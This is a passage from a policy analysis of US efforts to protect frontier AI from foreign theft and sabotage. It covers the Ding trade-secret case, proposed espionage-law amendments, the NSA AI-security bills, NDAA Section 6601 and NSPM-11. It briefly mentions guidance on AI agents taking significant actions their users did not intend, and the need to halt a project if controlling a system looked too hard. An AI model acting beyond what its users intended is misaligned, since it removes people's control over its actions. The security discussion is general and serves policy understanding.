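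A foreign instrumentality is an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. An ordinary private company in China doesn't qualify. The heavier charge, economic espionage, therefore depends on connecting the theft to a state. Ding argued before trial that he could not be guilty of it because no government had sponsored the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument because the law doesn't require a government to sponsor the theft, Courthouse News reported. The thief need only have intended or known that a foreign government would benefit.

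The Justice Department first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of theft. In February 2025 it expanded the charges to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secrets. Its evidence of a link to Beijing came from Ding's own business papers. He had cited Chinese government AI policy in slides for investors, and had applied to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach an international standard of computing power. A Zhisuan memo described plans to sell services to government agencies and universities.

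Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). After three hours, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, thought the verdict might be a turning point because prosecutors in such cases often struggle to prove intent to benefit Beijing directly (FDD, 2026).

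It did not last. The charges covered thefts up to April 2023, but the evidence about Chinese state bodies dated from that autumn. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria told prosecutors that he could not infer Ding's intent in April from what Ding did in September or October. The prosecutors replied that Ding had planned to work with the Chinese government from the start, and that he was still committing the same crime in December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his own laptop. Chhabria answered that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

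On 20 August Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and left the theft convictions in place. He wrote that the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He also saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in government. Better-drafted charges might have solved the problem of dates, but they would not have supplied this missing evidence.

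Ding's incompetence may have helped him, because a poorly planned theft leaves little evidence of whom it was meant to benefit. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The lawyers Christine Adams and Tony Brown argue in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026) that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent.

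On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Miller gives the fine as $2,500, but Business Today (2026) puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction. The Justice Department says another engineer, Chenguang Gong, got 46 months for a single count of trade secret theft after transferring more than 3,600 files. Gong's files concerned missile detection and other military technology, so the cases are not closely comparable.

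The government then turned to a law that does not require proof of a benefit to a foreign state. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related investment entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which President Biden signed in January 2023. The act covers foreign parties that engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) describes Ding as convicted of economic espionage, two months after the acquittal.

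### What S. 4615 would change

Two sections of the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), S. 4615, would amend the 1996 law. The bill also contains several provisions on AI security, but these two sections apply to all trade secrets.

Section 810 would expand the definition of a foreign instrumentality to include any organisation "domiciled in a covered nation", meaning China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A private start-up in Shanghai would then count just as a state-owned company does. Under that definition, prosecutors could have pointed to Rongshu, which was recruiting Ding while he copied files, and would not have needed the talent programme or the government customers. They would still have had to prove that he meant the theft to benefit Rongshu. Congress could not apply the change to Ding, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

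The argument for the change is that ownership matters little when Chinese law obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work. But the law would no longer distinguish an engineer who takes files to a private employer in China from one who works for Chinese intelligence. The wording also seems to cover the Chinese subsidiary of an American or European company, but not a privately owned Chinese business that incorporates in Singapore.

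Section 811 makes several further changes:

- **Intent.** Prosecutors could prove economic espionage by showing an intent to give a foreign government, instrumentality or agent "any advantage", or to injure or disadvantage the United States. The second option needs no foreign beneficiary, so it might reach an employee who publishes a model's weights knowing that this would harm the country.
- **Reach.** The law already applies abroad if the offender is American or if someone commits an act that furthers the offence in the United States. The bill would add cases where the victim is American, or where the offender used American financial infrastructure or communications in interstate or foreign commerce.
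- **Sending secrets abroad.** Knowingly transmitting a trade secret out of the country without authorisation would become an offence in itself, with up to five years in prison and no need to prove who was to benefit. An organisation would pay at least three times the secret's value to the victim, including the research costs it avoided. For weights that cost $78 million to train, the reported figure for GPT-4, the fine would be at least $234 million on training costs alone.
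- **Recruiting a thief.** Persuading or trying to persuade someone to steal trade secrets would carry up to ten years. A job offer would not be enough without an attempt to induce the theft.

The offence of sending secrets abroad is hard to apply to cloud storage because the bill does not define when a file stored online has left the United States. Ding, for example, put the files in an online account that he could open from the United States or China. Section 811 also ends by repeating section 810 word for word, probably because of a drafting error.

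The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence approved the bill by 14 votes to 3 on 20 May 2026, but both sections remain proposals. Two of the three opponents, Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich, explained their votes in the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), and neither objected to the trade secret provisions.

### What a prosecution cannot do

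Ding's trial began about two years after Google discovered the uploads, and no verdict could have recovered a copy he had already passed on. To recover its files, Google relied on his signed promise to delete them, which was false. If Ding never transferred the documents, as his lawyer said, Google was lucky. Had he stolen a model's weights, a single transfer to a server in China would have made the loss permanent.

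Prosecutors also need a defendant they can arrest. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and if Ding had caught his flight on 7 January, the case would probably have ended with an indictment. Section 811 would expand the law's reach and let prosecutors charge more people abroad, but it would not make those people easier to bring to court.

Chinese companies have also been hard to prosecute. The Justice Department spent 15 years on a case against the Pangang Group companies over DuPont's secret process for making a white pigment. It was the first prosecution of a Chinese state-owned enterprise under the 1996 law, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. In July 2026, days into the trial, the department dropped the charges in a way that bars it from bringing them again.

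The threat of prison is more likely to deter an employee with a career and a home in California than a foreign intelligence officer, who has little reason to fear it. But a sentence of under a year may not deter many employees either.

### The public record on stolen weights

As of December 2026, no foreign state is publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights. The Senate committee wrote in August that adversaries had "used or illicitly acquired American AI capabilities", but it did not cite any theft of weights. No state was behind the Meta and Mistral leaks, and September's joint advisory accused the six Chinese companies only of distillation.

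The absence of a publicly known state theft of model weights is weak evidence that none has happened, because few state operations become public, as RAND's experts noted. Google took 19 months to notice Ding's uploads, even though its own systems had recorded them. Weights should be easier to detect leaving a network than Ding's PDFs, but a state would also take more care than he did.

The committee wants counterintelligence officials and the FBI to brief AI developers on foreign threats and ask them to report signs of intrusion. Reporting would be voluntary, and the committee encourages the use of confidential channels, so the government could learn of a theft long before the public did.

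## The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act: two versions of an NSA plan

The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act is meant to prevent thefts rather than prosecute them afterward. It would have the NSA work out how to protect the most dangerous AI systems and share its advice with the companies that build them. The House version, H.R. 3919, would also have the agency study when the government should help build or oversee such systems. The Senate version, S. 3202, leaves out that study but also covers sabotage and the supply chain. Neither bill would impose requirements on developers, and neither has left committee.

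### The sponsors' case

When LaHood introduced the House bill, he chaired the intelligence subcommittee that oversees the NSA, and his co-sponsor Josh Gottheimer was its senior Democrat. The other two original sponsors, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, led the House's select committee on China for their parties. The sponsors' argument was mostly about China. The announcement, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2025), cites evidence that DeepSeek used distillation to extract insights from American models. LaHood made the same point in Fox News' *Rep. LaHood says new AI bill directs NSA to create 'security playbook'* and said the United States was ahead of China in AI, "but not by much".

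DeepSeek is an awkward example for this bill because distillation works through a public interface, while most of the bill concerns weaknesses inside data centres and developers' own systems.

The sponsors also described the bill as stronger than it is. In their announcement, they promised to protect AI systems "by implementing cybersecurity standards", but the NSA would only write strategies that nobody would have to follow. According to Fox News, LaHood said the bill focuses partly on restricting investment in China. H.R. 3919 contains nothing about investment, so he was probably describing several of his proposals together.

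In the Senate, Kelly made a broader case. He said that defence, critical infrastructure and much of the economy increasingly run on AI, and concluded, "If it's vulnerable, we're vulnerable", according to the Office of Senator Mark Kelly. His argument concerns sabotage as much as theft, because a hospital or power company that relies on a model suffers if someone corrupts it, even if nobody steals it.

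The NSA can already publish security advice without a new law. In May 2025 its AI Security Center and several partner agencies issued guidance on protecting the data used to train and operate AI systems. They recommended digital signatures to show nobody had altered the data, and records of where it came from. But they wrote mainly for organisations that use AI, especially the Pentagon and its contractors. The bills would have the agency focus on the companies that build the most capable models, and set deadlines for reporting to Congress.

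### The two texts compared

| Clause | House bill, H.R. 3919 | Senate bill, S. 3202 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | "AI Security Playbook", a set of strategies | Security guidance, which the NSA must also distribute |
| Threat | Theft | Theft and sabotage |
| Vulnerabilities to identify | Those of advanced data centres and developers | Those of covered AI technologies and the AI supply chain |
| What would help an attacker most | Models, their key components and core insights | Parts of the supply chain that would help someone build covered AI or compromise AI systems |
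| Defences | Ways to detect, prevent and respond to cyber threats | Ways to identify, protect against, detect, respond to and recover from them, with named measures |
| Government involvement | Identify any security levels that would require it | No provision |
| Secure government project | Describe a hypothetical one | No provision |
| Classified material | Optional annex | Optional annex, and required materials for briefing service providers |
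| Outside expertise | Developers, researchers and a federally funded research centre | The same, plus national laboratories, university centres and other agencies |
| First report to Congress | 90 days after enactment | 180 days |
| Final report to Congress | 270 days after enactment | 365 days |
| Clause against regulation | Covers the element on government involvement | No provision |
| New funding | None | None |

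The deadlines apply to reports on the Playbook or guidance, and neither bill sets a separate date for finishing the document. The first report would summarise progress and outline the remaining sections. The final report must include a public version, so a developer might wait nine months to see anything under the House bill, or a year under the Senate bill.

### What the Playbook would contain

H.R. 3919 lists five elements. The first is a survey of weaknesses in advanced AI data centres and at developers able to produce covered AI technologies. The NSA would concentrate on risks that ordinary computer systems don't face, or face in a milder form. One such risk might be that an attacker works out a model's structure by measuring the power its chips draw. This focus would keep the agency from repeating standard security advice, but much of the danger comes from ordinary security weaknesses,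 as Anthropic's lapses in 2026 showed.

Two months before LaHood introduced the bill, Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, published an investigation that suggests the data centres need such a survey. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, it found that relatively cheap attacks could disable leading AI data centres for months, and that intruders could steal or monitor the models inside. The House bill addresses only the second problem, because its Playbook is about theft.

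For the second element, the NSA would identify what a thief would gain most from: models and their key components, the core insights behind training, running and engineering them, and related information. A developer can't guard everything equally, so this ranking could be the most useful part of the Playbook. The House Select Committee on China's *The U.S. Must Win the AI Race* (2025) summarises a letter Moolenaar sent to the Commerce Department that month. In it, he called model weights the most sensitive component of an AI system and proposed that companies train all frontier models in the United States. The NSA might instead conclude that insights matter more to a Chinese laboratory that already has chips. Spies could use either ranking to choose what to steal, which is a good reason to keep some of it in the classified annex.

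The third element covers strategies to detect, prevent and respond to cyber threats. Bribery, planted employees and physical break-ins are not obviously cyber threats, and the bill mentions staff vetting and counterintelligence only in its fifth element, as features of a government facility. The text does not require the Director to advise private developers on them, but the Director could do so, since the Playbook's overall purpose is to prevent theft and the bill's definition of theft includes insider threats.

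Under the fourth element, the NSA would identify the levels of security, "if any", that would need substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing highly advanced AI. RAND had already named a likely candidate, SL5, the highest level on its scale. Government involvement could range from sharing intelligence about attackers or screening employees to running the computers or the whole project.

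The fifth element follows from the fourth. The agency would analyse how the government would help achieve those levels, and describe "a hypothetical initiative" to build covered AI in a highly secure government environment. It would have to consider at least:

- cybersecurity and the protection of model weights;
- insider threats, including staff vetting and security clearances;
- controls on access;
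- counterintelligence and measures against espionage;
- plans for emergencies.

To write the plan, the NSA would review industry documents, interview experts, hold roundtables and visit AI facilities. It would also work with a federally funded research centre that has studied how to protect AI models from nation-states, a description that fits RAND. The bill gives the agency no power to enter facilities or demand documents, so its survey of weaknesses would depend on what developers chose to show it.

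The House bill would allow these meetings to take place in private by exempting them from the federal law on advisory committees, which generally requires open meetings and public records. Companies would be unlikely to describe their weaknesses in public. But the exemption could also let a few large developers shape the advice for everyone without outsiders seeing how. The Senate bill has no such exemption, but the NSA could probably avoid the law by consulting people individually instead of setting up a committee.

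### The idea of a secure government AI project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had proposed a more ambitious project in November 2024. It recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental task. MeriTalk reports that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations. H.R. 3919 calls only for a description of a hypothetical project and would provide no money, site or permission to build anything.

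*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) considers how the government could develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at all tasks, without China stealing or crippling it. It is the fullest public account of what such a project might involve. The Harris brothers spent a year on the investigation for Gladstone and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, former intelligence officers and data-centre executives.

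Harris and Harris begin their case for a project with the state of private security, writing that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. During an earlier investigation, insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. If that is true, the public record is badly incomplete. But the insiders are anonymous and the brothers published no checkable evidence, so the allegation shows what some employees believed and does not establish that a theft took place.

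They also argue that competition discourages companies from fixing the problem. One former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company's leaders expected little punishment for bad security, whereas falling behind would mean losing their chance to build AGI first. He stressed that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking. A government project could accept slower research in return for better protection, which a company in a race can't easily do.

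The site would have to be new, in their view, because nobody can add protection against a leading state to a data centre after building it. Edouard Harris told TIME that dozens of existing sites could become "stranded assets". Many components come from China, and a spy or saboteur could exploit any of them. Replacing those suppliers would take years. Staffing would be just as difficult, since many frontier researchers are Chinese citizens and Beijing pressures people with family in China.

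The government also couldn't hide the project. Everyone the brothers consulted agreed that its electricity use would give it away. Intelligence specialists said that spreading the computers over several states wouldn't help because the links between the sites would be too exposed. China would know about the project from the start and would probably speed up its own work while trying to sabotage the American effort.

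The brothers reply that leaving AI to private companies invites the same response, since Chinese leaders would also have reason to attack a company they believed was close to a decisive weapon. That is a fair point, but a declared national project would be more provocative. It would signal to Beijing that the American government was seeking a decisive advantage, and the brothers recommend combining it with operations to delay China's progress.

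Other critics object to the comparison with the atomic bomb. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, consider the wartime programme too narrow a model and prefer the Apollo programme, which they describe as a whole-of-society effort. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies in general are misdirecting AI policy. One clear difference is that the Army was the only customer for the bomb, while AI developers have many customers and need their revenue. A sealed government site might protect a model well but make it almost useless to the economy. Harris and Harris recognise this problem and call for an "offramp" through which the project's results could reach the market.

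A further objection is political. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, rejects such plans as part of a long line of demands for central management of powerful technologies. Harris and Harris favour a project but share part of the worry, warning that superintelligence would concentrate power to an unprecedented degree. They want several people to approve major decisions, elected officials to have the final say, and overseers to speak directly to the researchers. They would also halt development after a serious breach, or if controlling the system looked too hard.

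H.R. 3919 would not require the NSA to address any of these safeguards. The agency would have to explain how to keep outsiders from stealing the AI, but not who inside the government could use it, who could stop the project, or what it would cost. The words "at a minimum" would let the agency add those questions, but it is not the obvious choice to answer them because it would probably use the system itself.

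Most of the objections are to building a project, and the House bill would only describe one. The main disagreement is about whether writing a plan is harmless. Harris and Harris expect the government to recognise the need for a project suddenly, in a crisis, and to wish it had prepared. An opponent of the project could accept that forecast and still oppose the study, because officials in a crisis tend to use whatever plan already exists. The case for the study is still stronger, because without it officials in the same crisis could start a project anyway, with less idea of how to protect it.

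### The clause against regulation

The House bill states that nothing in its fourth element authorises or requires "any regulatory or enforcement action" by the government. If the NSA found that nobody could protect a certain kind of model without federal oversight, no agency could cite that finding as legal authority to start overseeing developers.

The sponsors probably attached the clause to the fourth element because it is the only one that mentions government oversight of AI development. The other four only call for surveys, strategies and analysis, and no part of the bill gives the NSA power over a company, so a lawyer who argued that those four permit regulation because they lack the clause would have a weak case.

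The clause would not prevent Congress from using the NSA's findings later, or stop an agency from using powers it already has, such as the Commerce Department's authority over exports. In *Review*, Patrick Coyle (2025), who writes a blog on industrial security, thought the bill's lack of regulatory power and spending would remove much of what might worry Republicans. He also hoped the Playbook would become the starting point for binding requirements in a later Congress. Opponents of regulation could see that hope as a reason to vote no.

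The Senate bill has no equivalent clause, but it also leaves out the element on government involvement that made the clause necessary. Coyle (2026), in a second *Review*, was surprised that the bill never calls the guidance voluntary, and expected broad support once the sponsors made clear that it was. Adding the word would change little legally, because guidance binds nobody unless a law or contract makes it binding, and the bill contains no penalties or inspections.

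Voluntary guidance could still influence what a court regards as reasonable steps to protect a trade secret. If the NSA had published specific advice for AI developers, a defendant could point out that the company suing had ignored it. Following the advice would strengthen the company's case.

### What the Senate changed

The Senate bill, S. 3202, covers "theft or sabotage by foreign threat actors". The House bill covers only what would help a rival build advanced AI, while the Senate bill also covers access that could compromise the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of AI systems. In security, these terms mean keeping information secret, keeping it accurate and keeping a system running. Stealing weights breaches confidentiality, poisoning training data damages integrity, and disabling a data centre removes availability.

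The Senate bill also adds recovery to the list of defences. Recovery matters mainly against sabotage. Useful guidance would explain how often to save copies of a model during training and how to tell which copies an attacker has altered.

The bill defines the AI supply chain as models, the computing environments used to train and run them, training and test data, software frameworks, and other components needed to train, manage or maintain any AI system. This definition covers poisoned data and free software that has been tampered with. Chips probably count as components, but it is less clear whether the electricity supply does.

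The Senate bill lists four kinds of protective measure: procedures for guarding weights and other sensitive parts of a model, ways to reduce insider threats (including staff vetting), controls on network access, and counterintelligence. The House bill includes all four, but only as features of the hypothetical government project. Kelly and Young in effect turned the House's security plan for a government site into advice for existing companies. They left out security clearances, which make sense for a government workforce but not for a private one with many foreign employees.

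This makes the Senate bill more useful to developers in the short term, because a company can change its vetting or network controls this year, whether or not anyone ever builds a government site. But the bill would not require anyone to assess whether such measures are enough against a state that gives an operation top priority. S. 3202 assumes that good advice to private companies is the right remedy, an assumption the House bill would have the NSA test.

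The Senate version also adds a set of classified materials for briefing service providers. Classified briefings can include details that public guidance can't, such as which foreign intelligence service is using a certain kind of intrusion and against whom. The bill does not define service providers. The term most naturally covers the cloud companies and data-centre operators that host models, and may also include the developers. Attending a classified briefing generally requires a security clearance, so the engineers best placed to act on the information may be excluded.

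The two bills also differ in whom the NSA must involve. The Senate version requires the agency to consult, where appropriate, the Commerce Department's export control office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. Consultation could prevent agencies from giving developers conflicting advice, but it also takes time, which may be one reason for the longer deadlines. The Senate version limits the required review of companies' safety and security policies to publicly available documents, while the House bill does not.

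### What the definitions cover

Both bills protect "covered AI technologies", which they define almost identically as advanced AI systems with critical capabilities that, in the NSA Director's judgement, would pose a grave national security threat if a threat actor acquired or stole them. Examples include systems that match or exceed human experts in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters, offensive hacking, autonomous action, persuasion, research and development, or self-improvement. The definition covers systems built by companies, the government or a partnership of the two.

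The definition sensibly has no threshold for computing power or training cost, since training methods keep improving and a fixed threshold would soon miss dangerous models. But this leaves the Director alone to decide which models are covered. The bills set no deadline for these decisions, require no published list, and give developers no way to find out whether their models are covered or to object. This does little harm while the result is only advice, but it would matter a great deal if Congress later used the definition in a law with penalties.

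The definition also fits theft better than sabotage, even in the Senate bill, because it depends on what would happen if someone acquired the system. A model that balances a power grid might be worthless to a thief but disastrous if a saboteur corrupted it, yet the definition would not obviously cover it. Coyle ran into this problem when he proposed adding "artificial intelligence supported manufacturing" to the Senate bill's list of examples, to protect AI that controls industrial processes. The addition would not match the other examples, which are capabilities that are dangerous in an enemy's hands. S. 3202 partly avoids the problem by extending its main duty to AI systems and their supply chain in general.

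The bills define technology theft as any unauthorised acquisition, replication or appropriation of covered AI technologies or their components, including weights, architectures and core algorithmic insights. The methods covered include cyber attacks, insider threats, the exploitation of public interfaces and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces such as power use. The bills don't say how to tell distillation from heavy but legitimate use of a public interface. A company that pays for millions of answers may be testing a product or training a rival model on them. The NSA could leave this distinction vague in a document about defences, but a law that punished distillation would have to define it.

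Neither bill defines sabotage, and the House bill doesn't use the word. An ordinary reading covers deliberate damage, such as inserting a hidden flaw into a model. Whether it also covers posting misleading text on public websites in the hope that developers will collect it is less clear, as is whether it covers quietly delaying shipments of electrical transformers to American data centres, which Harris and Harris expect China to do. The NSA could choose a broad meaning for its guidance, but two agencies might then count different events as sabotage.

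Both bills define threat actors as states and other "highly resourced actors" capable of theft or, in the Senate bill, sabotage. Neither definition requires them to be foreign. The Senate bill's main duty specifies foreign threat actors, but the House bill's does not, so the House bill's Playbook could also cover a wealthy American competitor or a domestic criminal group. Both versions exclude amateurs, which is reasonable given a spy agency's priorities, although AI is making it easier for people with few resources to do serious damage.

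### Support and criticism

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on technology policy, endorsed the House bill the week it was introduced. The group's president, Brad Carson, called it "the first step toward hardening lab security" (quoted in MacKenzie, *New Bill Would Create “AI Security Playbook”*). The group relied on Gladstone's findings about both sabotage and theft, but the House bill covers only theft, so the Senate version would have matched its argument better.

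No leading AI developer appears to have taken a public position on either bill. Developers had little reason to oppose bills that would impose no duties on them and might bring them useful intelligence at public expense. The House bill's study of government involvement might have worried them more, but it came with the clause against regulation.

The choice of the NSA is more likely to cause unease. The agency knows better than almost anyone how states break into networks, because it does so itself. For the same reason, some people don't want it inside companies that hold the private conversations of millions of users. FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill* notes that the American Civil Liberties Union sued the agency in April 2024 for records of how it uses AI and how this affects civil liberties. The lawsuit was not about these bills. Neither bill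 limits what the NSA could do with information from interviews and site visits. A short clause allowing the agency to use that information only for security advice would address much of the concern.

### Where the bills stand

H.R. 3919 has gained two Democratic sponsors, Josh Harder and Eugene Vindman, but BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, records no action since the House sent it to the intelligence committee on 11 June 2025. PolicySoup's *H.R. 3919 (119th) Political Perspectives* still listed the bill with that committee in July 2026. S. 3202 was still with the Senate intelligence committee at the start of September, and PolicySoup's *S. 3202 (119th) Congressional Activities* listed no hearings or amendments.

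Coyle judged that S. 3202 was not politically important enough to get time on the Senate floor, and opposition doesn't seem to have held it back. Coyle thought its best chance was to be included in the intelligence authorisation bill for 2027. Vance (2026) reports in *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* that the House intelligence committee approved its version of that bill in July 2026, with AI among its priorities.

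By October 2026 the NSA (2026) was calling its AI Security Center the Super Intelligence Security Center. The new name would not stop the NSA from carrying out either bill, because both assign the work to the center "or successor office". Also that October, the NSA joined other agencies in publishing ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take significant actions their users did not intend, which it could do without either bill. Its duty to write guidance against theft and sabotage no longer depends on the bills either, because Congress created that duty in Section 6601 of the 2026 NDAA, which became law less than a month after Kelly and Young introduced S. 3202.

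## Section 6601: the security guidance that became law in December 2025

Section 6601 added to the legal duties of the NSA's AI Security Center, which must now write guidance on defending AI against foreign states. Congress set no deadline, asked for no report, and dropped the House bill's study of a secure government project. Developers do not have to follow the guidance, and the NSA may classify all of it.

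### From playbook to guidance

The two intelligence committees started with different proposals for the 2026 intelligence act. The Senate committee's bill, S. 2342, would have had the AI Security Center set up a research test-bed, a protected computing environment for studying AI security with frontier developers and outside researchers. The committee's section-by-section report on the bill, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), published in July 2025, lists no playbook.

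The House committee included the Playbook as Section 411 of its own bill, H.R. 5167, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The version the committee reported on 28 November follows H.R. 3919 closely and keeps both the study of a government project and the clause against regulation. The main change gives the NSA 180 days instead of 90 for its first report, and a year instead of 270 days for its final one.

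Negotiators from the two committees then agreed on a single text, which became Division F of the NDAA. They kept the House's subject but little of its wording. The required contents of the guidance resemble those in S. 3202, whose sponsors, Kelly and Young, both sit on the Senate committee. Section 6601 adds an item to the AI Security Center's list of functions in Section 6504 of the previous year's intelligence act. That approach probably comes from the Senate too, because the Senate's test-bed proposal, in the version the committee put forward again in 2026, would amend the same list. The negotiators dropped the test-bed, but Section 6601 lets the NSA provide computing resources to its partners, which may be a remnant of that proposal.

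The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, which is the negotiators' account of the bill, gives no reason for the cuts. It comments on drones, Treasury networks and security clearances, but not on Section 6601. It does tell the executive branch to comply with all direction in the two committees' earlier reports, and Section 6003 of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) gives the statement the same standing as one from a formal House-Senate conference.

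The House deadlines probably don't survive by this route. The House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) is a report on a bill whose Section 411 Congress did not enact, and the report's description of that section doesn't require anyone to carry it out.

### What the text requires

The full text appears in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025). AGORA gives 14 March 2025 as the date of proposal, three months before LaHood introduced H.R. 3919. The March date is probably that of the bill Congress used as a vehicle for the whole NDAA.

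The main duty is to develop guidance that defends AI against "technology theft by nation-state adversaries". Sabotage is missing from that sentence and appears only in the list of what the guidance must cover:

- weaknesses in advanced AI, with a focus on cybersecurity and on problems peculiar to protecting AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states;
- parts of the supply chain or development process that would help such a state build advanced AI, or let it compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of AI systems;
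- strategies to identify, protect against, detect, respond to and recover from those states' cyber threats.

The NSA must cover all of these, so guidance that ignored sabotage would fall short of the law. But the agency could list the ways to sabotage a model and then offer remedies only for cyber threats, without explaining how to protect a data centre's power lines or stop a bribed technician. The mismatch is probably an accident of combining a House bill about theft with Senate wording about theft and sabotage. It matters less than it would in a law with penalties, since nobody is likely to challenge the NSA for giving too much advice.

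| | H.R. 3919 | S. 3202 | Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Theft | Theft and sabotage | Theft in the main duty, theft or sabotage in the required contents |
| Attackers | States and other highly resourced actors | The same, but foreign only in the main duty | Hostile states |
| Work with developers | Required | Required | Optional |
| Final report to Congress | After 270 days | After 365 days | None |
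| Public version | Required | Required | Optional |
| Study of a government project | Yes | No | No |

Section 6601 also leaves out the bills' definitions. Without a definition of "covered AI technologies", the Director does not have to decide which models are dangerous enough to count, and the guidance can include a model that runs a power grid, which the bills' definition would probably have missed. But little in the text directs the NSA's attention to the frontier developers. Section 6601 doesn't define technology theft, so the NSA can decide whether distillation counts.

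The word "nation-state" may not cover a private Chinese company that distils an American model, a problem that also arose in the Ding case. The gap should matter little here, because a developer defends its interface in much the same way whoever is behind the false accounts.

### Secrecy and the missing deadline

The NSA must "publish" its guidance, but it may do so at a classified level and share it only with the agencies, researchers and companies that the Director considers appropriate. It could comply by sending a secret document to a few people with clearances. Some secrecy is reasonable, but entirely classified guidance would not reach most of the engineers who have to act on it. The text also doesn't require the NSA to give Congress a copy.

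Updates are also optional, which is a weakness because, by one estimate, attackers can now exploit a newly discovered flaw within ten hours.

If Congress had enacted Section 411 instead, the first report would have been due on 16 June 2026 and the final one, with a public version, on 18 December 2026. Section 6601 sets no deadline for the NSA. The negotiators knew that agencies do not always carry out statutory duties. In their explanatory statement, they complained that the Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon had still not set up the working group on lessons from the war in Ukraine required by the previous year's intelligence act, and that officials had not responded to repeated questions about it. They gave the officials 30 days to set it up. They made no similar demand about the AI guidance, although the committees can ask the NSA for a briefing at any time.

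The enacted version is stronger than the Playbook in one respect, because Section 6601 puts the guidance on the AI Security Center's permanent list of functions, where it stays until Congress removes it. Under H.R. 3919, the NSA could have considered the job finished after producing a set of strategies and two reports.

### What the NSA has published since

The NSA issued guidance on AI supply chains in March 2026, joined the September advisory on distillation by six Chinese companies, and in October helped write the ten practices for handling incidents with AI agents. It does not appear to have described any of these documents as the guidance that Section 6601 requires.

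The subjects overlap with the law to different degrees. The supply-chain guidance best fits the second item on the statutory list. The distillation advisory concerns theft by foreign companies, but only through distillation. The practices on agents address a different problem from an attack by a foreign state.

Section 6601 doesn't require the guidance to be a single document, so the NSA could argue that several publications together satisfy it. There would still be a gap, because none of these is mainly about the theft of weights from a developer's own systems, whether by an intruder or an insider. The agency may have covered that in a classified document, but the law gives outsiders no way to find out.

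The NSA published AI security advice before Congress enacted Section 6601, including guidance on training data in May 2025. A new NSA document on a relevant subject is therefore weak evidence that Section 6601 prompted it.

### Presidential Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders several measures that Section 6601 leaves out. It mainly aims to get AI to the armed forces and intelligence agencies faster, and it replaces the Biden administration's memorandum on the subject. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that NSPM-11 also aims to harden AI systems against foreign theft and manipulation.

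The memorandum gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA until 3 October to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the country's most advanced AI. The NSA works through the AI Security Center. Unlike Section 6601, the memorandum names distillation as one of the threats. The partnerships may include:

- sharing intelligence about threats;
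- joint red-team exercises, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses;
- help with vetting staff;
- security research that companies cannot do alone;
- better physical and cyber security at data centres;
- technical support like that given to defence contractors.

This list suits the threat better than the statute does. Staff vetting and physical security address bribery, planted employees and break-ins, where states have their greatest advantage over criminals. RAND also thought a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to reach SL5. But the agencies only "may" include anything on the list, so a partnership could consist of little more than occasional bulletins. Companies can also decline the government's help.

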